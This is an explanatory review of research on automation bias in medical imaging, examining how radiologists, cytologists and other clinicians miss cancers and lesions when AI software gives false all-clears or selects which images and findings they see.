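The other experiment, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, concerned the BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious the findings on a mammogram are. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that readers rated correctly in each situation:

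| Readers' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced readers, who had more than 15 years of practice on average, gave the wrong category more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong, according to the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*.

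These percentages combine cases where the suggested category was too low, which falsely reassures, with cases where it was too high, which raises a false alarm. Only the first kind bears on over-reliance on negative results, so the percentages are not miss rates. Even when a reader's answer is too low, it does not always lead to a missed cancer. If a reader chooses "suspicious" instead of "highly suggestive of malignancy", the woman should still have a biopsy.

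The table also lacks a column for readers working without AI. It compares mammograms that had correct suggestions with different mammograms that had wrong ones, and some of the gap could exist because the second group was harder to rate. Taib and colleagues improved on this by testing the same readers on the same mammograms with and without AI. They also used real errors from commercial software, whereas a researcher who plants an error may choose a cancer that such software would rarely miss.

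A more recent simulation suggests that correct ratings can hide harm, because trainee radiologists can rate an image correctly and still follow a wrong AI estimate when deciding whether the patient needs more tests. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, residents received AI estimates of cancer risk, some of them wrong. In 19.4% of the cases where residents chose the right BI-RADS category despite a wrong estimate, they still followed the AI in deciding what to do next. They chose a wrong category but the right plan in only 4.3% of evaluations.

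### Readers who overrule the AI

Other evidence suggests that readers are more suspicious of AI than of their colleagues. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) simulated double reading for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Four radiologists acted as second readers. On each mammogram, they saw boxes drawn by a first reader, either the AI or one of five other radiologists, and could accept, delete or add boxes. The researchers randomly chose which kind of first reader to use and whether to reveal it.

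Second readers had about twice the odds of overturning a wrong first reading when it came from the AI rather than from a human. They also corrected more errors when they knew whether the first reader was human or AI (19.1%) than when they did not (13.6%).

Sossavi and colleagues trace this effect mainly to false alarms, although it looks like the opposite of automation bias. A false box is easy to check because the reader knows where to look and can delete it if the finding is harmless. Some of the AI's false boxes were probably easy to recognise, since 33 marked large benign calcifications and 23 marked areas of normal tissue. A missed cancer is harder to correct because the second reader has to find it without a box.

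In the study, second readers corrected 193 of 394 false alarms (49%) from AI and human first readers combined, but they found only 20 of the 52 cancers (38%) that the first readers had missed.

The published sensitivities imply that about 14 of those 32 repeated misses followed an AI reading and about 18 followed a human reading. The AI and the human first readers had missed similar proportions of cancers when working alone, so this rough estimate gives no sign that second readers trusted the AI's omissions more than a colleague's. The omissions could still have been harmful. The second readers never read these mammograms without someone else's annotations, so nobody knows how many of the 32 cancers they would have found alone.

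Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human expert. If that holds for mammography, a second reader who can see a colleague's negative result may also search less carefully or dismiss more findings, and this effect would not show up in a comparison between AI and human first readers.

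Distrust of AI can cause misses too. In Sossavi and colleagues' experiment, second readers deleted 13 boxes that the AI had correctly placed on cancers. The researchers compare this with findings from ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish screening trial, where consensus discussions gave less weight to the AI's flags than to radiologists' flags. A reader who doubts the AI's positive results can still accept its wrong negative ones, so the same reader could delete a correct box on one mammogram and accept a false all-clear on the next.

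Experience may protect readers better against an AI's false alarms than against its omissions. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) tested nine radiologists on 20 scans of the brain's arteries, half of which had at least one false AI finding. Inexperienced readers rated the wrongly flagged arteries as certainly free of an aneurysm (a bulge in the vessel wall) in 63% of readings without AI, but in only 23% with it. Very experienced readers did so in 63% of readings both with and without AI.

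But Kim and colleagues tested only false positives. Every scan had at least one AI mark, so the readers never saw the AI report a whole scan as clear. The readers' comments suggest that they could have missed an aneurysm if the AI had missed it too. Many assumed that the makers of a commercial product must have tuned it to miss very little, and they showed little concern about what it might overlook.

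The NHS readers were also experienced, and they dismissed many false marks but still missed cancers that the software had not marked. Years of practice teach radiologists to recognise when a marked finding is harmless, but that skill may be of little use when the software fails to mark a cancer.

### From test sets to clinical miss rates

These experiments don't directly give a clinical miss rate, but they allow a rough estimate of the harm if readers behave the same way in practice. In the earlier example of 10,000 screened women, the AI missed three of the 60 cancers. If readers found 71% of those three without AI and 39% with it, they would miss about one more cancer per 10,000 women because of the AI's false all-clears.

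Readers would miss more cancers with a less cautious threshold. Of the women with cancer in Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' test set, 31% scored below 40. If the AI cleared the same share of the 60 cancers in the example, it would clear about 19, and the same drop in sensitivity would lead readers to miss six additional cancers. That estimate is probably too high, since the test set included women diagnosed up to two years after the mammogram, and some of their cancers may not have been visible on it.

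These calculations assume that the drop would be the same in a clinic, but there are reasons to expect it to be larger or smaller. The software was wrong on 28 of the 60 mammograms in Taib and colleagues' test set. Readers who notice that many errors should become more cautious, and the NHS readers had little previous experience with AI that might have led them to trust it. In routine screening, a reader may see thousands of correct all-clears before a wrong one. Paola Clauser, a Viennese radiologist whose editorial Hall quotes, warns that readers used to good performance might not notice if the software gets worse after an update. Reliance could therefore be stronger in practice than in the experiment.

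The test set could also exaggerate the harm because two-thirds of its mammograms showed cancer, compared with fewer than one in 100 in screening. Readers who see cancer often are likely to be more alert and more willing to recall patients. The low specificity of the unaided readings suggests this, although it may also reflect the researchers' choice of healthy mammograms that looked suspicious to software. If readers in a clinic found fewer than 71% of the AI-missed cancers without help, a false all-clear would have fewer correct decisions to overturn.

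The type of cancer matters for the same reason. Bernstein and colleagues planted the AI's errors on tumours that radiologists almost always saw without it, so nearly every miss with AI was an additional one. Real software tends to miss disease that is harder to see. In Sossavi and colleagues' study, the eight cancers that the AI missed averaged about 10 mm, against 16 mm for all the cancers. Readers are likely to miss some of these small tumours with or without AI.

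The test conditions also differed from ordinary work. The chest radiologists had only frontal views and no patient histories, and the readers in Sossavi and colleagues' study had no earlier mammograms for comparison. None of the decisions affected patients, and radiologists may search harder when a mistake could harm someone. But in ordinary work they read long lists of exams with interruptions, and Bernstein and colleagues note that their participants were probably less tired than they would have been during a clinical shift.

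Double reading would catch some of the cancers that a single reader misses when the AI wrongly reports none. It would probably catch fewer if both readers see the AI's result, because both may then rely on it and miss the same cancer.

The choice of cases adds further uncertainty. Taib and colleagues' statistical test indicates that the drop was not just chance in which ten readers took part, but the result still depends on 14 cancers. Another 14 might be easier to see or have more marks elsewhere on the image, and the drop among the same readers could then be much smaller, or larger. Sánchez therefore treats the result as a sign that readers are susceptible, not as an estimate of how many cancers they miss in practice.

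## How does a missing mark change the way a reader searches?

When AI is available, readers tend to look directly at less of the breast, and they become less willing to recall women whose mammograms the AI has cleared. Either change can cause a reader to miss a cancer. The evidence for the change in recall is stronger, because researchers have measured it on cancers that the AI actually cleared.

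### Two routes to a miss

Reduced search tends to produce misses where the reader never looks at the cancer, while a raised diagnostic threshold tends to produce misses where the reader looks at it but dismisses it. *The effects of gaze-display feedback on medical students' self-monitoring and learning* traces this distinction to research by Kundel and colleagues on small, faint targets such as lung nodules. Readers have to look straight at such a target to detect it, but they may still fail to recognise it.

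An eye tracker helps to tell the two apart. It shines infrared light at the reader's eyes and uses the reflections to work out where on the screen they are pointing. Researchers then check whether the reader's gaze ever came to rest near the missed cancer, and for how long. They usually sort misses into three kinds:

- In a search error, the gaze never rests on the area around the cancer.
- In a recognition error, it rests there for a second or less.
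- In a decision error, it rests there for longer than a second, and the reader still does not recall the woman.

The one-second limit is a convention, and a long look doesn't prove that the reader consciously noticed anything. Still, long looks at missed lesions are common. Radiologists tend to look longer at abnormalities they miss than at ones they correctly find. According to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, search errors account for more than a third of the cancers that radiologists miss.

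### Where readers look when AI is available

Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, tracked the eyes of 12 Dutch screening radiologists as they read 150 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. The radiologists read them first without AI and then, at least 52 days later, with software called Transpara. Transpara's risk category appeared as soon as they opened a mammogram, and they could click a button to see marks on the suspicious regions, each with a score out of 100.

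| Average per mammogram | Without AI | With AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the breast the reader looked at | 11.1% | 9.5% | 0.004 |
| Time spent looking at the cancer | 4.4 s | 5.4 s | 0.006 |
| Time before first looking at the cancer | 3.4 s | 3.8 s | 0.13 |
| Total reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s | 0.33 |

The researchers drew a circle around each fixation, with a radius of about 3 cm on the screen at a normal viewing distance, and measured the share of the breast that the circles covered. The figures are low partly because the monitor was large and showed all four images at once.

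Overall, the radiologists' sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% with AI (p = 0.06), and specificity hardly changed. Gommers's doctoral thesis, *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation* (2026), includes the full study and breaks down the misses by type. The percentages correspond to about 21 search errors, 50 recognition errors and 94 decision errors without AI, and about 10, 24 and 81 with it. Misses of every type became less common, though the software had rated most of these cancers as highly suspicious.

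AI marks may make readers less likely to find a cancer outside the marked regions. Readers looked at about 14% less of the breast with AI. They spent longer on the cancers, so the reduction must have come mostly from other areas. They also covered more of the breast before turning on the marks (7.5%) than afterwards (4.7%), so a reader who finds an unmarked cancer will probably do so before turning them on. Gommers and colleagues acknowledge that reduced coverage could increase the risk of missing cancers that the AI has not detected. They also note that experienced radiologists look directly at less of an image than novices and still perform better, so lower coverage can be a sign of efficiency.

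The experiment could not show which of these applies to AI-cleared scans, because the software put none of the 75 cancers in its low-risk category. All 47 women in that category were healthy. Radiologists read their mammograms in 20.1 seconds with AI and 25.1 seconds without it, and wrongly recalled fewer of them with AI. In the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers said that a low score probably reassured readers and helped them move faster through clearly normal cases.

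The order of the readings is also a problem. The radiologists had already read the same mammograms three times for an earlier experiment, and the AI session came last. Familiarity might have led them to look around less, which could explain some of the fall in coverage, though it would not explain why they spent longer on the cancers.

A small experiment on chest X-rays makes this more plausible. In *Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display* (2025), three radiologists looked at about 10 percentage points more of the lungs, on average, when software drew boxes around suspicious areas. The numbering of the sessions suggests that they read with the boxes first. If so, readers in both experiments covered less of the image in the later session, with or without AI. On the X-rays where the software had missed the abnormality, one radiologist's accuracy was 17% with the software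 and 67% without it, while the other two did slightly better with it. Three readers are far too few for a reliable average, but their results show how differently individuals can respond to the same display.

### Cancers that the AI scored as low risk

Gommers's thesis reports a second experiment, which deliberately included more of the software's mistakes. Nine radiologists read 150 mammograms in three ways, in random order: without AI, with the risk category shown at once and the marks available on request, and with everything shown at once. Mammograms that scored below 43 appeared as low risk and had no marks. The published percentages imply that the software rated nine of the 75 cancers and 36 of the 75 healthy women as low risk.

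| Mammograms the AI cleared | No AI | Marks on request | Everything shown at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers recalled, out of 81 readings | 22 | 16 | 10 |
| Healthy women recalled, out of 324 readings | 38 | 18 | 18 |

Radiologists found fewer of the nine cancers when they could see the AI's incorrect low-risk category. With so few cancers, the decrease was not statistically significant for either AI format after Gommers corrected for multiple comparisons. The difference between the two formats could also be due to chance, since both showed the reader the low-risk category immediately.

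A broader measure did show a significant effect. Gommers combined the nine cancers with the 39 healthy women whom the software had scored too high, and calculated how often a radiologist rated a woman with cancer as more suspicious than a healthy one. This happened 38% of the time without AI and 21% to 23% with it. The figures are below 50% because in these cases the cancers looked harmless and the healthy breasts looked suspicious. They show that the AI's errors misled readers, but they don't separate the effect of false all-clears from that of false alarms.

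An eye tracker was running during this experiment. Gommers plans to analyse the recordings, which could show whether the radiologists looked at the nine cancers before dismissing them.

### Experiments with older CAD

Researchers noticed the same problem with computer-aided detection (CAD) before deep learning. In 2004, Alberdi and colleagues reported that readers who used CAD found fewer of the cancers it had left unmarked than readers who worked without it. In 2013, Povyakalo and colleagues found that CAD helped less skilled readers with relatively easy cancers but hindered the most skilled readers with difficult ones. An average across all readers can hide these effects because the gains and losses partly cancel out.

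According to Gommers, Drew and colleagues found in 2012 that people who searched with CAD concentrated on the marked areas and covered less of the image than people without it. Klein and colleagues found that CAD improved performance, reduced eye movements and shortened the search. Most of this research involved older software or people who were not radiologists.

Kunar and colleagues concluded in 2017 that CAD marks cause over-reliance, which is harmful when the marks are wrong. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports three further experiments. In all three, people missed more cancers and raised more false alarms when the CAD cue was incorrect.

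Experiments of this kind usually test people with no medical training. In *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*, for example, participants searched 200 mammograms, and the researchers had pasted a cancer into 12 of them. The researchers made sure the cancer was easy to distinguish once a participant looked straight at it, so a participant who missed it had probably never looked at it. The experiments are therefore informative about the first route to a miss, but much less so about radiologists, who often look at a faint shadow and have to judge whether it matters.

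Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024) note in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* that people can rarely search exhaustively and have no clear memory of where they have already looked. A reader of a complex image therefore has to decide at some point that they have seen enough. Software that marks suspicious regions could shorten the search by giving the reader a reason to stop once they have checked those regions. An image without any marks may give them a reason to stop even earlier.

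### Why rare cancers are easier to miss

An all-clear also signals to the reader that cancer is unlikely, and people miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* summarises a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

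In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe report the same effect in radiologists. They slipped mammograms with known cancers into ordinary screening work, after which about 1% of cases had cancer. They also showed the same mammograms to readers in a laboratory test where half the cases had cancer. Readers missed cancers in the clinic that they found in the laboratory. Lack of effort is an unlikely explanation, since the readers in the clinic believed they were examining real patients.

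The effect does not appear in every experiment. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses when lesions were rare, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy.

People searching for rare targets stop sooner and often never look at the target they miss. They also get used to answering "nothing there" and may give that answer too quickly. Radiologists may well do both when they read a long list of AI-cleared mammograms.

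In the earlier example of 10,000 women, 6 in 1,000 had cancer overall, but only 0.5 in 1,000 of those the AI had cleared. A reader who works through the cleared scans as a separate list is therefore looking for something 12 times rarer than usual. Among the remaining scans, the rate rises to about 14 in 1,000, a little more than double the overall rate. Hall (2025), in *Mammography Study*, quotes an editorial in which Wolfe similarly notes that removing half of all scans would only double the rate of cancer in the rest. Laboratory experiments have mostly compared rates of 50% and 1%, so it is uncertain how much more readers would miss at 0.05%. A direct test would be very slow, because each reader would see so few cancers.

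The 2024 reader study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues examined both prevalence and AI. Half of its 758 mammograms came from women with cancer. Three radiologists double-read the mammograms and held consensus discussions, first without AI and then with it six weeks later. The researchers compared the results with the decisions other radiologists had made about the same mammograms in ordinary screening.

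| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

The study radiologists found many more of the cancers than the original readers, but they also recalled a third of the healthy women. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually realised how common cancer was in the test set and became more willing to recall women. The results may also have differed because the original readers were different people and had access to biopsy histories and any symptoms the women had reported.

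AI moved the study radiologists towards its own balance of more misses and fewer false alarms. With it, they missed 39 cancers that they had found without it, and found 16 that they had previously missed. The losses were mainly among smaller tumours. The radiologists detected 119 invasive cancers of 15 mm or less with AI, down from 134 without it, and 128 larger ones, also down from 134.

The radiologists' suspicion ratings give some evidence of how these misses happened. In the individual readings, radiologists changed a decision from positive to negative 168 times, and in 161 of these cases they had originally rated the mammogram 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. They almost never dropped a finding rated 4 or 5. This fits a raised threshold. However, faint features are also the easiest to overlook in a quick search, and the radiologists read much faster with AI, so quicker searching could also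 explain the pattern.

### Is it rational to look less?

Signal detection theory, a mathematical model of decisions under uncertainty, can show how much less suspicious a reader should be of a scan that the AI has cleared.

Suppose we use a score to represent how suspicious each mammogram looks to the reader. Scores for healthy women follow a bell curve with a mean of 0, and scores for women with cancer follow one with a mean of 2. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1. The reader recalls every woman whose score is above a threshold.

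1. **The unaided threshold.** Without AI, the reader finds 85% of cancers. On a bell curve, 85% of values lie above a point 1.04 standard deviations below the mean, so the threshold is 2 − 1.04 = 0.96. About 17% of healthy women also score above it.
2. **How evidence and prevalence combine.** The odds that a woman has cancer equal the odds before the reader looks, multiplied by the strength of the evidence in the image. That strength is the likelihood ratio, which says how many times more common a score is among women with cancer than among healthy women. For a score of *x*, it is e^(2*x* − 2), so its natural logarithm rises by 2 for every standard deviation.
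3. **The effect of the all-clear.** The AI's result lowers the cancer rate from 6 to 0.5 per 1,000. The odds fall from 6:994 to 0.5:999.5, or by a factor of about 12.
4. **The new threshold.** If the costs of a miss and a false alarm are unchanged, the reader should still recall a woman at the same final odds of cancer. The evidence in the image must therefore be 12 times stronger. The natural logarithm of 12 is 2.48, so the threshold rises by 2.48 ÷ 2 = 1.24 standard deviations, to 2.20.
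5. **The new sensitivity.** The threshold is now 0.20 above the mean for women with cancer, and about 42% of them score higher than that.

A perfectly rational reader would find 85% of cancers without AI, but only 42% of those on scans the AI had cleared. In return, false alarms on cleared scans would fall from about 17% to 1.4%. If the AI clears 6,000 women, of whom 3 have cancer, the reader would recall about 80 healthy women instead of 1,000 and miss, on average, 1.3 more cancers. If the reader's original threshold was optimal, they consider one missed cancer about as bad as 180 false alarms, so avoiding more than 700 false alarms for each additional miss is worthwhile by their own standards.

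The calculation assumes that human and AI errors are independent once we know whether a woman has cancer. This means that the cancers the AI clears must be no harder for a human to detect than those it flags, and the healthy women it clears must look no more normal than those it flags. Gommers's second experiment shows that this is unrealistic. Radiologists reading without AI found 79.6% of the cancers that the software had flagged but only 27.2% of those it had cleared. They also wrongly recalled a smaller share of the healthy women it had cleared than of those it had flagged.

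A rational reader's sensitivity falls further if the AI and the reader tend to miss the same cancers. If cancers on cleared scans scored 1 on average instead of 2, the original threshold would catch about half of them. The optimal threshold would catch only about 3%, because the image would rarely provide enough evidence to outweigh the AI's all-clear. The 42% figure is therefore an illustration, and the rational sensitivity for real cancers on cleared scans may be even lower.

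A fall in sensitivity therefore does not prove bias on its own. In Taib and colleagues' experiment, readers' sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% on the cancers that the AI had missed, about as large a drop as in the example, where the readers reason correctly. Cancer was common in the experiment and the AI was often wrong, so a reader who knew this should have changed their threshold much less. But the readers may have trusted the AI as much as would be reasonable in ordinary screening.

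To identify bias, researchers also need to know how many false alarms the readers avoided and how reliable the AI is. One possible sign of bias is that a reader raises their threshold too far. If the reader in the example believed that the cancer rate on cleared scans was 0.1 per 1,000, when it was really 0.5, their sensitivity would fall to about 16%. Another possible sign is that a reader misses more cancers without a matching reduction in false alarms, which would suggest that they were no longer gathering enough evidence from the image.

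Neither sign is clear in the experiments where we can check for them. In Gommers's second experiment, recalls of healthy women on cleared scans fell from 38 to 18. Under the same model, a reader who searched as well as before but became strict enough to produce that fall would recall the cancers in about 13 of the 81 readings. The radiologists recalled them in 16 readings with one AI format and 10 with the other. A higher threshold is therefore enough to explain the result, although the numbers are too small to rule out poorer searching. The results from Al-Bazzaz and colleagues are more favourable to AI. Sensitivity fell, but specificity rose enough that the estimated separation between healthy women and women with cancer increased from about 1.3 to 1.75.

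Readers can also trust an AI too little. In Gommers and colleagues' first experiment, the software distinguished cancers from healthy cases better on its own than the radiologists did with its help. Wolfe, quoted in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, concludes that the readers could have trusted it more.

But a decision that is rational for the reader can still weaken a safeguard. If a screening programme relies on readers to catch cancers the AI misses, and assumes they will find 85% of them, as they do without AI, it will overestimate the protection they provide. In the example, readers would catch about one of the three cleared cancers, rather than the expected two or three.

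The model also assumes that the reader searches the whole image before deciding how much evidence to demand. Stopping the search early saves time and may also be reasonable when there is a long queue of scans, but it carries a different risk. A reader with a high threshold will still recall a woman with an obvious tumour, whereas one who stops early can miss even an obvious tumour in a part of the breast they never looked at.

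## What is hidden when clinicians see only what the AI selected?

Readers in the mammography experiments could see the whole examination alongside the AI's result. Other clinicians start from material the AI has produced from the scan, such as a draft report, a written summary or a set of key images. If the AI leaves out an abnormality, the clinician gets no hint of it and can find it only by going back to the full scan.

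Radiologists can easily check a wrong statement in an AI-drafted report, as they can a false mark on an image, because they know where to look. But they have to search both lungs to discover that a draft omits a nodule, and hospitals adopt drafts partly to save that work.

### Why a finding may not appear

The AI may have missed a finding, or it may not have been built to look for it. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026) studied chest X-ray software at a Singapore hospital. The software reports ten findings, including nodules, fluid around the lung and an enlarged heart. Radiologists had to type in anything else, such as a catheter or a bone lesion. Making the software better at finding nodules would not help with a bone lesion, but radiologists who know the ten findings can predict this kind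 of omission.

The AI may also have detected the finding but given it a score too low to display. Lunit's mammography software, for example, shows no mark for scores below 10. A lower threshold would reveal the finding, but it would also produce more false marks. The reader sees no mark whether the AI missed a nodule or scored it just below the threshold.

It is less certain that people are worse at noticing omissions than at noticing false statements. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) finds this weakness in language models that check AI-written clinical notes, but it cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the planted omissions and about the same share of the planted factual errors. Sossavi and colleagues' second readers, by contrast, corrected a smaller share of missed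 cancers than of false alarms. Whether omissions are harder to catch may depend on the material. A physician can compare a short message with the patient's question, but a radiologist has to find the missing abnormality by eye.

### Draft reports

Radiologists who start from an AI draft no longer have to dictate a report from scratch. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* compares their work to that of a senior radiologist verifying and editing a trainee's report.

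In one large comparison of chest X-ray reports, AI drafts omitted findings about as often as radiologists did. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review, reports that raters identified false-negative findings in 18.5% of their 8,580 assessments of AI drafts and 17.8% of their assessments of radiologists' reports. Several raters assessed the same reports, so the number of separate X-rays was smaller. Drafts can still do harm when the rates are similar, because the AI and the radiologist may omit different things, and a radiologist who edits a draft may fail to add a finding that they would have reported if they had started with the image.

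Sridharan and colleagues counted how often radiologists changed the AI's findings. Eight radiologists reported 1,054 chest X-rays without AI, then again with it after a four-week break. In the second session, the software showed each of its findings as a tag with a probability and a heat map, and the radiologist accepted or rejected it. They rejected at least one finding on 492 X-rays (46.7%), but added one of their own on only 33 (3.1%).

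This lopsided result shows that the radiologists did not accept everything the AI suggested, but it does not show that they overlooked its omissions, because software that flags findings readily produces many false tags and leaves little to add. If the Singapore drafts had omitted findings in 18.5% of cases, the radiologists would have restored about one in six, but the two studies used different software and different definitions of an omission. The radiologists' own reports from the first session would be a better comparison. If a radiologist had reported a nodule without AI but left it out when the draft did, the draft would probably be the cause. Sridharan and colleagues set out to measure speed rather than accuracy.

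The time savings were largest for X-rays that the software classed as normal. The median time from opening one of these to finalising the report fell from two minutes to 12 seconds. Radiologists in Shin and colleagues' study were similarly quick, taking a mean of 13.1 seconds over AI-cleared X-rays even when they could not see the AI's result. Much of the saving in Singapore probably came from not having to write the report. The radiologists there had also seen the X-rays before, and a different computer system timed each session.

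These timings do not show whether the radiologists examined the X-ray before they looked at the tags. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes a workflow in which sending the X-ray to the AI, receiving a draft report and pasting it into the reporting software takes about three seconds. The radiologist can then edit the text, but could still choose to study the image first. Under that hospital's normal procedure, a senior physician checks every report written by a junior one, but if both start from the AI's draft, any finding it omits will be missing from the text they both read.

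Drafts can also help radiologists find more abnormalities. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, another systematic review, describes a study in which AI drafts cut the reading time for chest X-rays from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds. Sensitivity for a widened mediastinum, the space between the lungs, rose from 84.3% to 90.8%. The study's corresponding author worked for the company that developed the AI. Even if the gain is real, an average like this can hide lower sensitivity on the X-rays where the draft omitted the finding.

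### Selected fields in cervical cytology

Laboratories that screen for cervical cancer have used computer-selected images for two decades. A cytologist examines a slide of cells from the cervix for signs of cancer or precancerous changes. The ThinPrep Imaging System, which US regulators approved in 2003, selects 22 fields of view on each slide. A rival system, FocalPoint, selects ten, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Cervical Cancer Screening and Diagnosis*.

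Murphy, Weatherhead and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy*, describe a rule based on the 22 fields the software selects. If all 22 look normal, the cytologist reports the slide as negative without screening the rest of it. If any look abnormal, the cytologist reviews the entire slide. This works well when the software has selected some of the abnormal cells, because the cytologist will then look for others. But if all the abnormal cells lie outside the 22 fields, the cytologist has no reason to look further.

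A technical failure is much easier to notice than a badly chosen set of fields, which comes with no warning. In *Comparison of the Diagnostic Utility of Manual Screening and the ThinPrep Imaging*, the machine could not initially process about 300 slides because of problems such as air bubbles, so the researchers knew which ones to clean and scan again.

Murphy and colleagues compared the 22 fields with a newer system, Genius, which scans the whole slide and shows a gallery of the cells its AI selects as relevant. Two teams of one cytologist and one pathologist each reviewed 750 cases with both systems, at least two weeks apart. The reference was the laboratory's original diagnosis.

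| | ThinPrep, 22 fields | Genius, AI gallery |
|---|---|---|
| Originally abnormal, called abnormal again | 66 of 87 (75.9%) | 74 of 87 (85.1%) |
| Originally negative, called negative again | 1,348 of 1,402 (96.1%) | 1,290 of 1,402 (92.0%) |
| Mean review time per case | 138 seconds | 70 seconds |

The difference on abnormal slides could be due to chance (p = 0.126), but the difference on negative slides almost certainly is not. Two of the eight authors work for Hologic, which makes both systems.

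The choice of reference makes these figures hard to interpret. The laboratory's routine system was ThinPrep, so cytologists had presumably made most of the original negative diagnoses from 22 fields. If the Genius gallery showed abnormal cells outside those fields, the comparison would count a correct result as a false alarm. Murphy and colleagues suggest inexperience with the new system as one reason for the lower agreement on negative slides. They may well be right, but only a full review of the disputed slides could separate the two explanations. The study also included few serious cases. Of the 87 abnormal slides, 56 were in the mildest category and only six showed definite or possible high-grade changes.

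Finding out what the selection hides requires screening whole slides that cytologists have already called negative. *Introduction of the Thin Prep Imaging System™ (TIS)* (Chivukula, Saad and colleagues, 2007) describes how a Pittsburgh hospital did this as a quality check and training exercise when it introduced the ThinPrep system in December 2004. Seventeen cytotechnologists each manually rescreened 200 of these slides, or 3,400 in all. Without such a check, laboratories examine whole slides mainly when the fields already look suspicious, which creates verification bias, discussed in the next section.

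### Selected images in capsule endoscopy

In capsule endoscopy, the patient swallows a small camera that films the inside of the bowel. The video takes so long to review that developers have built tools to pick out the most relevant images, such as the one in *Evaluating the Performance of the TOP100 Tool*. A reader who starts with the selected images can return to the video if one looks suspicious or if they do not explain the patient's symptoms. Checking against symptoms is a useful safeguard because it does not depend on the AI having selected the right image. For example, unexplained bleeding is a reason to return to the video even when every selected image looks normal.

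Studies of AI-assisted reading have mostly found that it helps. In *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy*, two readers reviewed 249 examinations with and without software that drew boxes around suspected lesions. They found 98.8% of 1,550 lesions with AI and 86.4% without it, and the mean reading time fell from 17.9 to 13.7 minutes with AI. The 1,550 probably exclude any lesion that everyone overlooked, so the true sensitivities may be lower. The review *Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging* gives pooled sensitivities of 92.4% with AI and 86.0% without it, though their confidence intervals overlap.

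These gains do not necessarily apply to readers who see only selected images. The software in the 249-examination study added boxes to a video, so the reader could still notice a lesion without a box. If the software had removed the part of the video that showed the lesion, the reader could not have seen it.

Readers can miss things even when they have the full video. *From macroscopic screening to microscopic characterization* cites a Japanese study of mucosal breaks (small injuries to the bowel lining). Trainees found 47% of them without AI and 55% with it, while experts found 84% and 87%. A good AI selection could therefore lead to fewer misses overall than an unaided review of the whole video, even if it hides a few lesions completely. *AI-Assisted Double-Headed Capsule Endoscopy* reports high accuracy and shorter reading times, and recommends using the AI as an aid with expert oversight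 until further studies have validated it.

### Do referring clinicians open the images?

The doctor who ordered the scan might catch an omission in the radiologist's report, but only by opening the images. Judging by computer logs, ordering doctors in some specialties open the images for about half of all scans.

Alvin and colleagues at Johns Hopkins checked who had opened 7,438 neuroradiology examinations, mostly scans of the brain and spine. Health Imaging, a news site, reports that clinicians opened the radiology report in 85.7% of cases and the images in 53.2%. They opened the images without the report in fewer than 1.2%, so they must have opened only the report in about a third of cases. In 13.1%, nobody opened either. Health Imaging's *Researchers analyze why radiology exams are missed, what can be done* gives this last figure as 8.4% for the same number of examinations, perhaps because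 the two analyses counted views differently.

Health Imaging's *Do referring clinicians actually view MSK radiology reports?* describes a similar pattern that another Johns Hopkins team found for 8,143 scans of bones, joints and muscles. Clinicians opened the images in 48.1% of cases and only the report in 51.9%. Even orthopaedic surgeons, who often need to see a fracture for themselves, relied on the report alone 54.5% of the time. The proportion was higher for CT (68.3%) than for plain X-rays (48.3%).

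Emergency doctors often look at scans before the radiologist has reported on them. At Staten Island University Hospital in 2010 and 2011, they opened 46% of CT scans before a report was available and never opened another 21%, according to Ridley in *SIIM*. They left only about 6% of X-rays unopened. A doctor who looks at a scan first forms an impression without the report, and may later notice that the report leaves something out.

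Doctors report reviewing images more often than these logs suggest. In *Decoding collaboration obstacles*, a 2026 survey of 59 clinical specialists, 62.7% said they always reviewed the images themselves and another 33.9% said they usually did. The surveyed doctors may have reviewed images more often than those at Johns Hopkins, but people also tend to overstate their good habits. Even a referring doctor who opens the images may look only at the abnormality that the report describes.

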